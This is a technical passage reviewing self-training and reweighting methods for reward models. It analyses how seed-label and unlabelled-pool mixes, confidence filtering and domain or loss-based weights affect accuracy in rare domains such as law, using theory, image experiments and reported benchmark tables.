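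In self-training, the teacher and student are usually versions of the same model. The closest case in the theory is one where they have identical features. Then q = p and μ′ = μ, and the unlabelled share cancels out:

(u − ℓ)μ + (t − u)μ = (t − ℓ)μ

The student's error equals the teacher's for any mix of unlabelled data, because copying the teacher already fits the pseudo-labels perfectly, as it does for a classifier trained on its own soft labels. Adding the seed labels wouldn't change that. The result doesn't depend on the mistake in the proof.

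The pool of unlabelled prompts can therefore affect a self-trained model only through something the theory leaves out. In SSRM, that could be the hard labels, the confidence threshold or changes to the model's features during fine-tuning. Extra legal prompts could help only through one of these, or through new information such as a second judge's labels.

The mix of seed labels does matter in this case. Suppose m = 10 again, with law as the minority, chat as the majority, and the total number of seed labels fixed. By the corrected formula, raising law's share of the seed labels from 1% to 10% would cut the error on law from 10.8 to 5.8 and the error on chat from 1.9 to 1.6. Raising law's share of the unlabelled pool by the same amount would change neither error.

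These figures illustrate the theory and don't predict reward accuracy. The theory uses squared error, fixed features and many more labels than parameters. It also assumes that the same rule determines the right answer in both groups, which is doubtful for domains such as Chat and Chat Hard.

### Balanced and unbalanced photos

Liu, Dong and Lei tested the theory on four image datasets:

- Waterbirds has waterbirds and landbirds, mostly against matching backgrounds.
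- BFFHQ has faces in which age and gender are strongly linked.
- BG-COCO, which they built themselves, has mostly cats indoors and dogs outdoors.
- ImageNet-9 has nine kinds of object, with backgrounds that either match the object or are random.

The minority share of the original training set is 5% for Waterbirds and BG-COCO, 0.5% for BFFHQ and zero for ImageNet-9. Five pretrained vision models served as teachers and students, giving ten pairs. Training changed only each model's final classification layer, so the features stayed fixed, as in the theory.

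They first gave the teacher balanced labels and raised the minority share of the pool from zero to 50%, or as far as the number of minority photos allowed. They then gave the teacher labels with the original imbalance and raised the pool's minority share from that level to 50%. The table shows how many of the ten pairs changed in the direction the theory predicts. "Gain" is the student's accuracy minus the teacher's. ImageNet-9 has no clearly defined worst group.

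| Dataset | Balanced labels: average gain rose | Balanced labels: worst-group gain rose | Unbalanced labels: average gain fell | Unbalanced labels: worst-group gain fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 10 | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| BFFHQ | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| BG-COCO | 9 | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| ImageNet-9 | 7 | – | 9 | – |

Adding minority photos to the unlabelled pool nearly always helped when the labels were balanced, but usually reduced the gain when they were unbalanced, even for the worst group. The teacher's labelled data stayed the same as the pool changed, so a smaller gain means a less accurate student.

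The second pattern is less consistent. Balancing the pool reduced the worst group's gain in 22 of 30 cases, and the ten pairs reuse the same five models, so they aren't independent tests. The experiments also don't show why the gain fell. The teacher probably mislabelled many minority photos, so a balanced pool would have contained more wrong labels, but the theory also predicts a loss from the mismatch in shares.

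The Jigsaw results fit the first pattern, since Zhu and colleagues balanced the labelled comments before balancing the unlabelled ones. Nam and colleagues' group-specific thresholds are a partial exception to the second pattern. They helped the rare group even though it had very few labels, but they made results worse for the other groups.

### Retraining on confident examples

Liu, Dong and Lei also propose a remedy that doesn't require knowing which group each example belongs to. After training the student on the pseudo-labels, they keep the examples in the pool it is most confident about and retrain it on the teacher's labels for them. SSRM also selects examples by confidence, but it uses the confidence of the model that produced the labels.

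The retraining uses a more forgiving loss, called generalized cross-entropy. If the student gives the teacher's label a probability c, then

loss = (1 − c^q) / q

Here q is a setting between 0 and 1, unrelated to the q in Theorem 2. As q approaches zero, the formula becomes the ordinary loss, −log c. With q = 0.7, the loss for a label to which the student assigns 90% probability is about 0.10, roughly the same as the ordinary loss. For a label to which it assigns only 1%, the loss is 1.37 instead of 4.61. Teacher labels to which the student assigns very low probability therefore have less influence.

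The table shows the relative improvement over ordinary weak-to-strong training, so a rise from 50% to 55% accuracy would count as 10%.

| Dataset | Balanced labels, unbalanced pool: average | Same: worst group | Unbalanced labels, balanced pool: average | Same: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 6.3% | 10.1% | 7.7% | 32.2% |
| BFFHQ | 5.5% | 4.1% | 3.1% | 3.6% |
| BG-COCO | 10.5% | 11.8% | 4.5% | 3.7% |
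| ImageNet-9 | 12.2% | – | 11.2% | – |

Average accuracy improved in 67 of the 70 combinations of dataset, model pair and setting. On Waterbirds, the method also beat an earlier one that adds a loss to encourage confident predictions.

With unbalanced labels and a balanced pool, selecting the confident part of the pool mattered more than the new loss. Retraining on the whole pool instead lowered worst-group accuracy by 8.6 points on Waterbirds, 3.7 on BFFHQ and 5.4 on BG-COCO. Using the ordinary loss lowered it by only 1.5 to 2.4 points.

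In this setting, the confident examples came almost entirely from the majority group. The filter therefore undid much of the balancing and brought the pool closer to the teacher's labelled data, which is better according to the theory. Losing minority examples is usually a drawback of confidence thresholds, but here it seems to have helped the worst group.

But the confident examples also nearly always had correct labels, so the improvement could come from removing wrong labels, restoring the original mix, or both. Removing minority photos at random until the mix matched the original would help separate these explanations, because it would change the mix without making the remaining minority labels more accurate.

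The remedy may also be harder to use than it appears. Liu, Dong and Lei chose the size of the confident subset and the value of q by trying several combinations. When they needed separate validation data, they took it from the group-balanced test collection. A developer with few legal labels might not have a balanced set to tune them on.

### Adding prompts from a neglected domain

The results suggest that adding unlabelled prompts from a neglected domain may mostly give a reward model wrong labels unless the developer also adds seed labels from that domain. This is an inference from regression theory and image data. The groups in those experiments differed in background, age or gender, while prompt domains can differ in the knowledge needed to judge an answer. Adding seed labels also matters less for rare but easy domains, where most of the new labels should be correct, than for hard ones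 such as law.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) supports the concern about mismatched data. It found that when the unlabelled data differed from the teacher's training data, students rarely used their own abilities as fully as when the two matched.

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* tested reward models directly, but with a different mismatch. It trained student models on a weaker reward model's labels for one preference dataset, then tested them on datasets that weren't in their training data. A Qwen3-8B student trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data beat its 1.7B teacher by 1.48 points on that dataset, but by only 0.52 points on RAIL, another safety dataset. Adding a loss that encourages confident predictions didn't reliably improve transfer.

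The paper's remedy penalises the student for moving too far from its pretrained internal representations. It was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons, but a Qwen student trained with it on HelpSteer3 still scored 2.61 points lower than its weak teacher on Anthropic's helpfulness data. These results show that transfer can't be relied on to replace pairs from the new dataset. The experiments never added such pairs, so they don't test whether pseudo-labelled ones would help.

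Another approach is to estimate how reliable each label is instead of changing the mix of prompts. *Trust Functions* (2026) does this using the weak teacher's internal activations. If such estimates remained accurate for legal prompts, a developer could add many of these prompts and keep only the labels judged reliable. But the developer would need to test the estimates on legal pairs with trusted labels.

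The test proposed earlier, with law at 1% or 10% of the seed labels, could answer this question for reward models if it also set law at 1% or 10% of the unlabelled pool. If the image results hold for reward models, raising law's share of the pool should help more when law makes up 10% of the seed labels. If it helps just as much at 1%, developers could improve a rare domain without paying for more human judgements.

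## Can reweighting the training loss protect weak domains?

Reweighting changes how much each domain counts in the training loss without adding data, so a developer who can't afford more judgements on legal prompts can make the existing ones count for more. The evidence on reweighting comes mostly from reward models and policies trained on outside labels. Self-training makes it much harder to choose the weights.

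### Weights based on a domain's size

The simplest scheme weights each pair by the inverse of its domain's share of the data. With the 100,000 chat comparisons and 1,000 legal ones from the first example, a legal pair would count 100 times as much as a chat pair, so the two domains would have equal influence.

This makes training noisier. A common approximation for weighted data is

effective number of pairs = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

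By this measure, the 101,000 comparisons would be worth about 4,000 equally weighted ones for anything the model learns from both domains. Every wrong legal label would also count 100 times as much as a wrong chat label. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) prefer a milder weight, log(1 + 1/share), in *DISCO Balances the Scales*. It would make a legal pair count 6.6 times as much as a chat pair and raise law's share of the loss from 1% to 6%, while the comparisons would still be worth about 79,000 equally weighted ones.

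More weight on law can also harm chat directly. *RM-OPD* gives the approximate effect of one small training step of size η, which for two domains is

change in chat loss ≈ −η × ( w_chat × |g_chat|² + w_law × (g_chat · g_law) )

Here w is a domain's weight and g is the gradient of its loss. If the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, the second term is negative, and a large enough weight on law makes performance on chat worse. In one of the paper's experiments, training a judge on mathematics alone lowered its accuracy on safety from 71.9% to 68.9%.

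Inverse-frequency weights correct only for rarity. A domain that is common but hard gets a low weight, however badly the model does there.

### Raising the weight of the worst domain

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, set the weights from the losses instead. They trained policies directly on preference pairs, but their objective works for a reward model too. If L_d is the average loss in domain d, ordinary training minimises the average over all pairs, while worst-group training minimises

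the largest L_d of any domain

Switching all the weight to whichever domain is currently worst would make training unstable, so Group Robust Preference Optimization shifts it gradually. Each domain has a weight α_d, and the weights add up to 1. An update multiplies each weight by a factor that grows with the domain's loss, then rescales them:

new α_d = α_d × exp(η × L_d) / (sum of the same product over all domains)

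The model then takes a training step on the reweighted loss, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose chat and law both start with a weight of 0.5, chat has a loss of 0.3, law has a loss of 0.7, and η is 0.5.

- Chat's weight becomes 0.5 × exp(0.15) = 0.581 before rescaling.
- Law's becomes 0.5 × exp(0.35) = 0.710.
- Dividing by their sum, 1.290, gives 0.45 for chat and 0.55 for law.

If the losses didn't change, law's weight would reach 0.69 after four updates. Once law's loss fell below chat's, law's weight would start to decrease.

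The full algorithm draws one pair at a time and divides the pair's loss by its domain's share of the data, so rare domains don't lose influence because they are drawn less often. Ramesh and colleagues prove that this converges when only the model's last layer is trained. In their guarantee, the number of steps needed is inversely proportional to the smallest domain's share, so training needs ten times as many steps when that share is 1% as when it is 10%.

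The first test of Group Robust Preference Optimization used artificial data with two groups and 300 preference pairs. When the groups differed only in size, the method did slightly better than inverse-frequency weights. When they differed only in difficulty, inverse-frequency weights had no effect, but the method still reduced the worst group's loss. Its advantage was clearest when the groups differed in both. In some other artificial settings, a version with a squared loss overfitted and chose worse actions than unweighted training did.

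The test on real data trained Gemma-2B on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Compared with unweighted training, the worst group's loss and accuracy improved, and the gap between the best and worst groups narrowed. The paper plots these results without giving exact numbers, and it doesn't report an average across the countries. The weight moved to the second and fifth groups, which had done worst at the start. If the paper numbers the countries in the order it lists them, these were Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most data, so inverse-frequency weights would have given its loss less weight.

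Ramesh and colleagues warn that concentrating on the worst group can lower average performance. They suggest mixing the changing weights with fixed ones:

weight of domain d = (1 − χ) × fixed weight + χ × α_d

With equal fixed weights and χ = 0.5, neither domain's weight in the example could fall below 0.25. The paper leaves the choice of χ to later work.

A high loss doesn't always mean that more training would help. If people split 70 to 30 on every pair in a domain, even a perfect model has a loss of 0.61. Worst-group training would keep adding weight to that domain even though there is nothing left to learn.

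### Why pseudo-labels mislead the weights

In self-training, the loss mostly measures how well the model agrees with its own labels. If the model picks an answer with probability c and that pick becomes the label, its loss on the pair is −log c, whether or not the pick is right. With a confidence threshold of 0.8, the labelling model's loss on any kept pair is at most about 0.22. A low loss therefore doesn't distinguish a domain where the model is confidently wrong from one it has mastered.

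Suppose the model is equally confident in every pick it makes within a domain. The last two columns show the weights after four updates with η = 0.5, starting from equal weights and holding the losses fixed.

| Domain | Confidence | Correct labels | Loss on pseudo-labels | Loss on trusted labels | Weight from pseudo-labels | Weight from trusted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90% | 95% | 0.11 | 0.22 | 32% | 10% |
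| Law | 95% | 60% | 0.05 | 1.23 | 28% | 73% |
| Creative writing | 80% | 80% | 0.22 | 0.50 | 40% | 17% |

Reweighting by loss on the pseudo-labels gives law the least weight because its loss is lowest, although it has by far the most wrong labels. Creative writing gets the most weight, but the reward model's confidence there already matches its accuracy, and the remaining loss could reflect differences in taste.

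Restarting each round from the original model, as SSRM may do, would only partly solve this. All domains would then start with similar losses, but the loss would fall fastest where the pseudo-labels are easiest to reproduce, and these can include consistent mistakes, such as always picking the longer answer.

The weights therefore have to come from trusted labels in each domain that are held out of training. If the model trained on those labels, it would learn to fit them, and the loss on them would fall too. With 50 trusted pairs per domain, the standard error of law's loss in the table would be about 0.2, which is usually small enough to identify law as the worst domain. Detecting smaller differences between domains would require more pairs.

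In a domain with many wrong pseudo-labels, extra weight should go only to the seed labels. Suppose 12% of a domain's training pairs have seed labels, all correct, and the rest have pseudo-labels, of which 31% are correct. Overall, 39% of the domain's labels are correct. Multiplying the whole domain's weight by five doesn't change that share, and it gives the wrong labels more influence on training. Multiplying only the seed labels' weight by five raises the correct share of the total weight to 59%, which is enough for training to favour the right answers.

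### Choosing weights with trusted labels

In *Patterning in Practice*, the earlier experiment on reducing a preference for long answers, Wang and colleagues used trusted labels from RM-Bench to weight each training pair. The pairs themselves had outside labels.

They sampled many slightly altered versions of a trained Gemma 2 9B reward model. If versions with a low loss on a training pair also tend to have a low loss on RM-Bench's Hard comparisons, giving that pair more weight should improve Hard accuracy. They estimated this effect for each of about 74,500 pairs, then calculated the weights that should raise the loss on Easy comparisons and lower it on Hard ones. When a weight was negative, they swapped the preferred and rejected answers.

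The version that made the model favour refusals of harmless requests set its targets by difficulty alone. A second version set separate targets for each domain. The table averages Easy, Normal and Hard accuracy and adds the score on RewardBench 2.

| Test | Before | Targets by difficulty | Targets by domain and difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, Chat | 64.5 | 68.6 | 69.4 |
| RM-Bench, Math | 56.9 | 57.0 | 58.1 |
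| RM-Bench, Code | 51.4 | 51.8 | 51.4 |
| RM-Bench, Safety | 94.5 | 88.4 | 95.4 |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4 | 76.0 | 73.1 |

Separate targets prevented the decline on safety but lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points, three times as much as the simpler version did. They also required swapping the labels of 18% of the training pairs, compared with 5% for the simpler version. Wang and colleagues looked at both benchmarks while choosing their settings, so neither is a fully independent test.

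Accuracy on code, the weakest domain, stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing, even though the second version gave code the most weight. The most likely explanation is that the training pairs contained too little usable information about code, which reweighting could not add.

On math, Hard accuracy rose by 22.7 points while Easy accuracy fell by 17.2, so the model relied less on length without becoming much better at judging mathematics.

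Estimating the effects took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 processors, and each new set of targets required retraining. The weights from the simpler version could be reused, and they raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points on the 2B version of Gemma and 13.6 on the 27B version, but by only 2.8 on Llama 3.1 8B.

### Reweighting without domain labels

Some methods identify difficult examples during training, which would help if the prompts had no domain labels. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) trains a reward model to do well on any mix of data within a chosen distance ρ of the training mix. For each small batch, the algorithm finds the example weights within that distance that maximize the loss, then takes a training step with those weights.

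With the distance measure in their main experiments, this moves a share ρ of the total weight from the pairs with the lowest loss to the pair with the highest. In a batch of ten pairs with ρ = 0.2, the weights of the two easiest pairs drop to zero and the weight of the hardest rises from 10% to 30%. At ρ = 1, the hardest pair gets all the weight. That pair may be a valuable example or a mislabeled one.

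They trained Gemma-2B-it on 400,000 outside-labelled pairs and tested it on RewardBench. The scores are averages of five runs.

| ρ | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.5 | 45.0 | 81.0 | 66.8 | 72.3 |
| 0.1 | 96.6 | 44.3 | 80.8 | 68.9 | 72.7 |
| 0.2 | 97.1 | 42.5 | 80.9 | 71.4 | 72.9 |
| 0.4 | 87.2 | 33.5 | 71.2 | 52.1 | 61.0 |
| 1.0 | 60.6 | 32.3 | 48.2 | 44.7 | 46.4 |

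At ρ = 0.2, Reasoning gained 4.6 points, which Mandal and colleagues emphasise, but Chat Hard, the weakest domain, lost 2.5. The loss is better established than the gain, at about 3.5 times its standard error compared with 1.9 times. Protecting the hardest pairs in each batch evidently did not protect the weakest domain. Larger values of ρ lowered accuracy in every domain, and a developer would need trusted labels to know when to stop increasing ρ.

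An earlier method, by Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, applies a similar idea to the policy. A classifier sorts the policy's answers into two groups, choosing the split that makes their average rewards differ as much as possible. The policy then trains to maximise

average reward − β × variance of the average reward between the groups

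The two steps alternate, so the groups change as the policy does. The method also lets the policy move further from its starting point on the more difficult group. Zheng and colleagues report that it outperforms ordinary PPO on general assistant tasks and text summarisation.

This approach compares rewards across prompts, but Bradley–Terry scores are comparable only within a prompt. If the reward model overrates invented court cases, legal prompts will have high rewards and won't look difficult.

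Neither method would find confident mistakes in pseudo-labels. Mandal and colleagues' algorithm would miss them because their loss is low, and the other method would miss them because their reward is high.

### Weights that ignore the loss

Wrong pseudo-labels can't distort a weight that depends only on the amount of data, but such a weight can't detect them either. *RM-OPD* provides the best evidence for using these weights in a reward model. It first trains one generative judge each for mathematics, code and safety, using outside labels. A single student model then writes its own judgements, and the judge for the relevant domain assigns a probability to each token.

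The training batches contained equal numbers of prompts from each domain, but judgements of mathematics were much longer. They supplied 63% of the tokens, compared with 22% for code and 15% for safety. *RM-OPD* corrects this with the weight

weight of a domain = target share / share of the tokens in the batch

With equal targets and these overall shares, the loss weight is 0.53 for a mathematics token, 1.52 for a code token and 2.26 for a safety token. The table compares the student with and without these weights, using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Each domain's score is the average of four tests.

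| Domain | Without weights | With weights | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 86.1 | 86.0 | −0.1 |
| Code | 70.4 | 73.9 | +3.4 |
| Safety | 76.1 | 78.6 | +2.5 |

The two domains with fewer tokens improved, and performance on mathematics barely fell. The gain on code is less certain than it looks, because much of it comes from one test with 73 pairs, where the weighted model got seven more right. Without that test, the average gain on code is 1.4 points.

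For self-training, this suggests checking whether long answers or verdicts give one domain more influence than its share of the prompts would. But correcting for length doesn't fix wrong labels. *RM-OPD* warns that when a specialist is confidently wrong, the student learns to repeat the mistake.

Zhou and colleagues' method, DISCO, weights the rewards in GRPO, so it changes the policy and not the reward model. Ordinary GRPO would cancel these weights when it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so DISCO only subtracts the group's mean.

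Each reward gets two weights. One is the logarithmic weight for rare domains, and the other is

difficulty weight = 1 / average reward of the sampled answers

The paper calls this average "self-consistency", but it is the policy's success rate rather than a measure of agreement between the answers, because each answer scores 1 if it matches the known correct answer and 0 otherwise. If one of four answers is right, the difficulty weight is 4, and the final values are 3 for the right answer and −1 for each of the others. If three are right, the values are 0.33 for each right answer and −1 for the wrong one. The harder prompt therefore has three times as much total influence as the easier one. If none is right, all the values are zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

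Zhou and colleagues trained six small models on 4,000 prompts, with 75% from one domain and about 8% from each of three others. DISCO had a higher average than ordinary GRPO on five of the six. The largest gain was on Qwen3-0.6B, from 36.5% to 40.9%.

That model's gains were largest when factual questions dominated the training data. Accuracy rose from 57.9% to 82.6% on classifying film reviews, from 22.3% to 35.7% on the MATH problems, and slightly on the factual questions. When mathematics dominated, the model improved in the other domains but got worse at mathematics, with accuracy falling from 43.4% to 41.7% on MATH and from 58.9% to 55.2% on GSM8K.

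The domain weights probably don't account for most of DISCO's improvement. Used alone on three models, they changed the average by −0.3, 0.0 and +0.7 points compared with ordinary GRPO. With the difficulty weight added, the changes were +1.6, −0.1 and +1.7. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, DISCO averaged 47.8%, higher than the 46.7% from ordinary training on balanced data, so it must have done more than correct the imbalance.

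Self-training provides no correct answers from which to calculate the difficulty weight. Using agreement with the majority answer instead would give the most weight to prompts on which the policy's answers vary most. The majority answer is probably least reliable on those prompts. Prompts on which every answer makes the same mistake would have no effect.

### More weight or more labels?

New labels add information about a domain, while weights only change how much the model uses the information it already has. In the *RM-OPD* experiments, training a specialist on about 25,000 labelled pairs from its domain raised accuracy over the untrained judge by 13.2 points in mathematics, 11.1 in code and 16.5 in safety, while the domain weights added at most 3.4 points. This comparison is rough and favours labels, because the untrained judge had more room to improve and 25,000 pairs is a lot of labelled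 data.

Like extra pseudo-labels, reweighting is most promising for a domain that is rare but easy. In a hard domain, the money is probably better spent on labels. Both approaches can start with collecting trusted pairs, which a developer needs to set the weights and can also use to find where new labels are most needed.

Checkable rewards can replace some of those purchases. Of the 25,000 mathematics pairs in *RM-OPD*, 24,277 came from problems whose answers a program could verify. Such a check can correct the reward model's confident mistakes because it doesn't depend on the model's scores. In law, a program could check whether a cited case exists but not whether the argument built on it is sound, so people would still have to judge most of the answer.

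No experiment with these six methods used a self-training loop. Ramesh et al., Mandal et al. and Wang et al. trained on fixed outside labels, and Zhou et al. used correct answers. Zheng et al.'s policy learned from a separate reward model. *RM-OPD* comes closest, because the student learns from its own judgements, but its teachers are frozen and were trained on outside labels.

Two earlier results do come from self-training, though not of reward models. Guo and colleagues' repeat-based padding has the same effect as giving more weight to problems with few correct solutions, but they had an answer key to remove wrong solutions. An and colleagues had no answer key when they balanced the pseudo-label loss in their face classifier, and the balancing still helped. Reweighting can therefore work with imperfect pseudo-labels, at least when the model is right about most of them.
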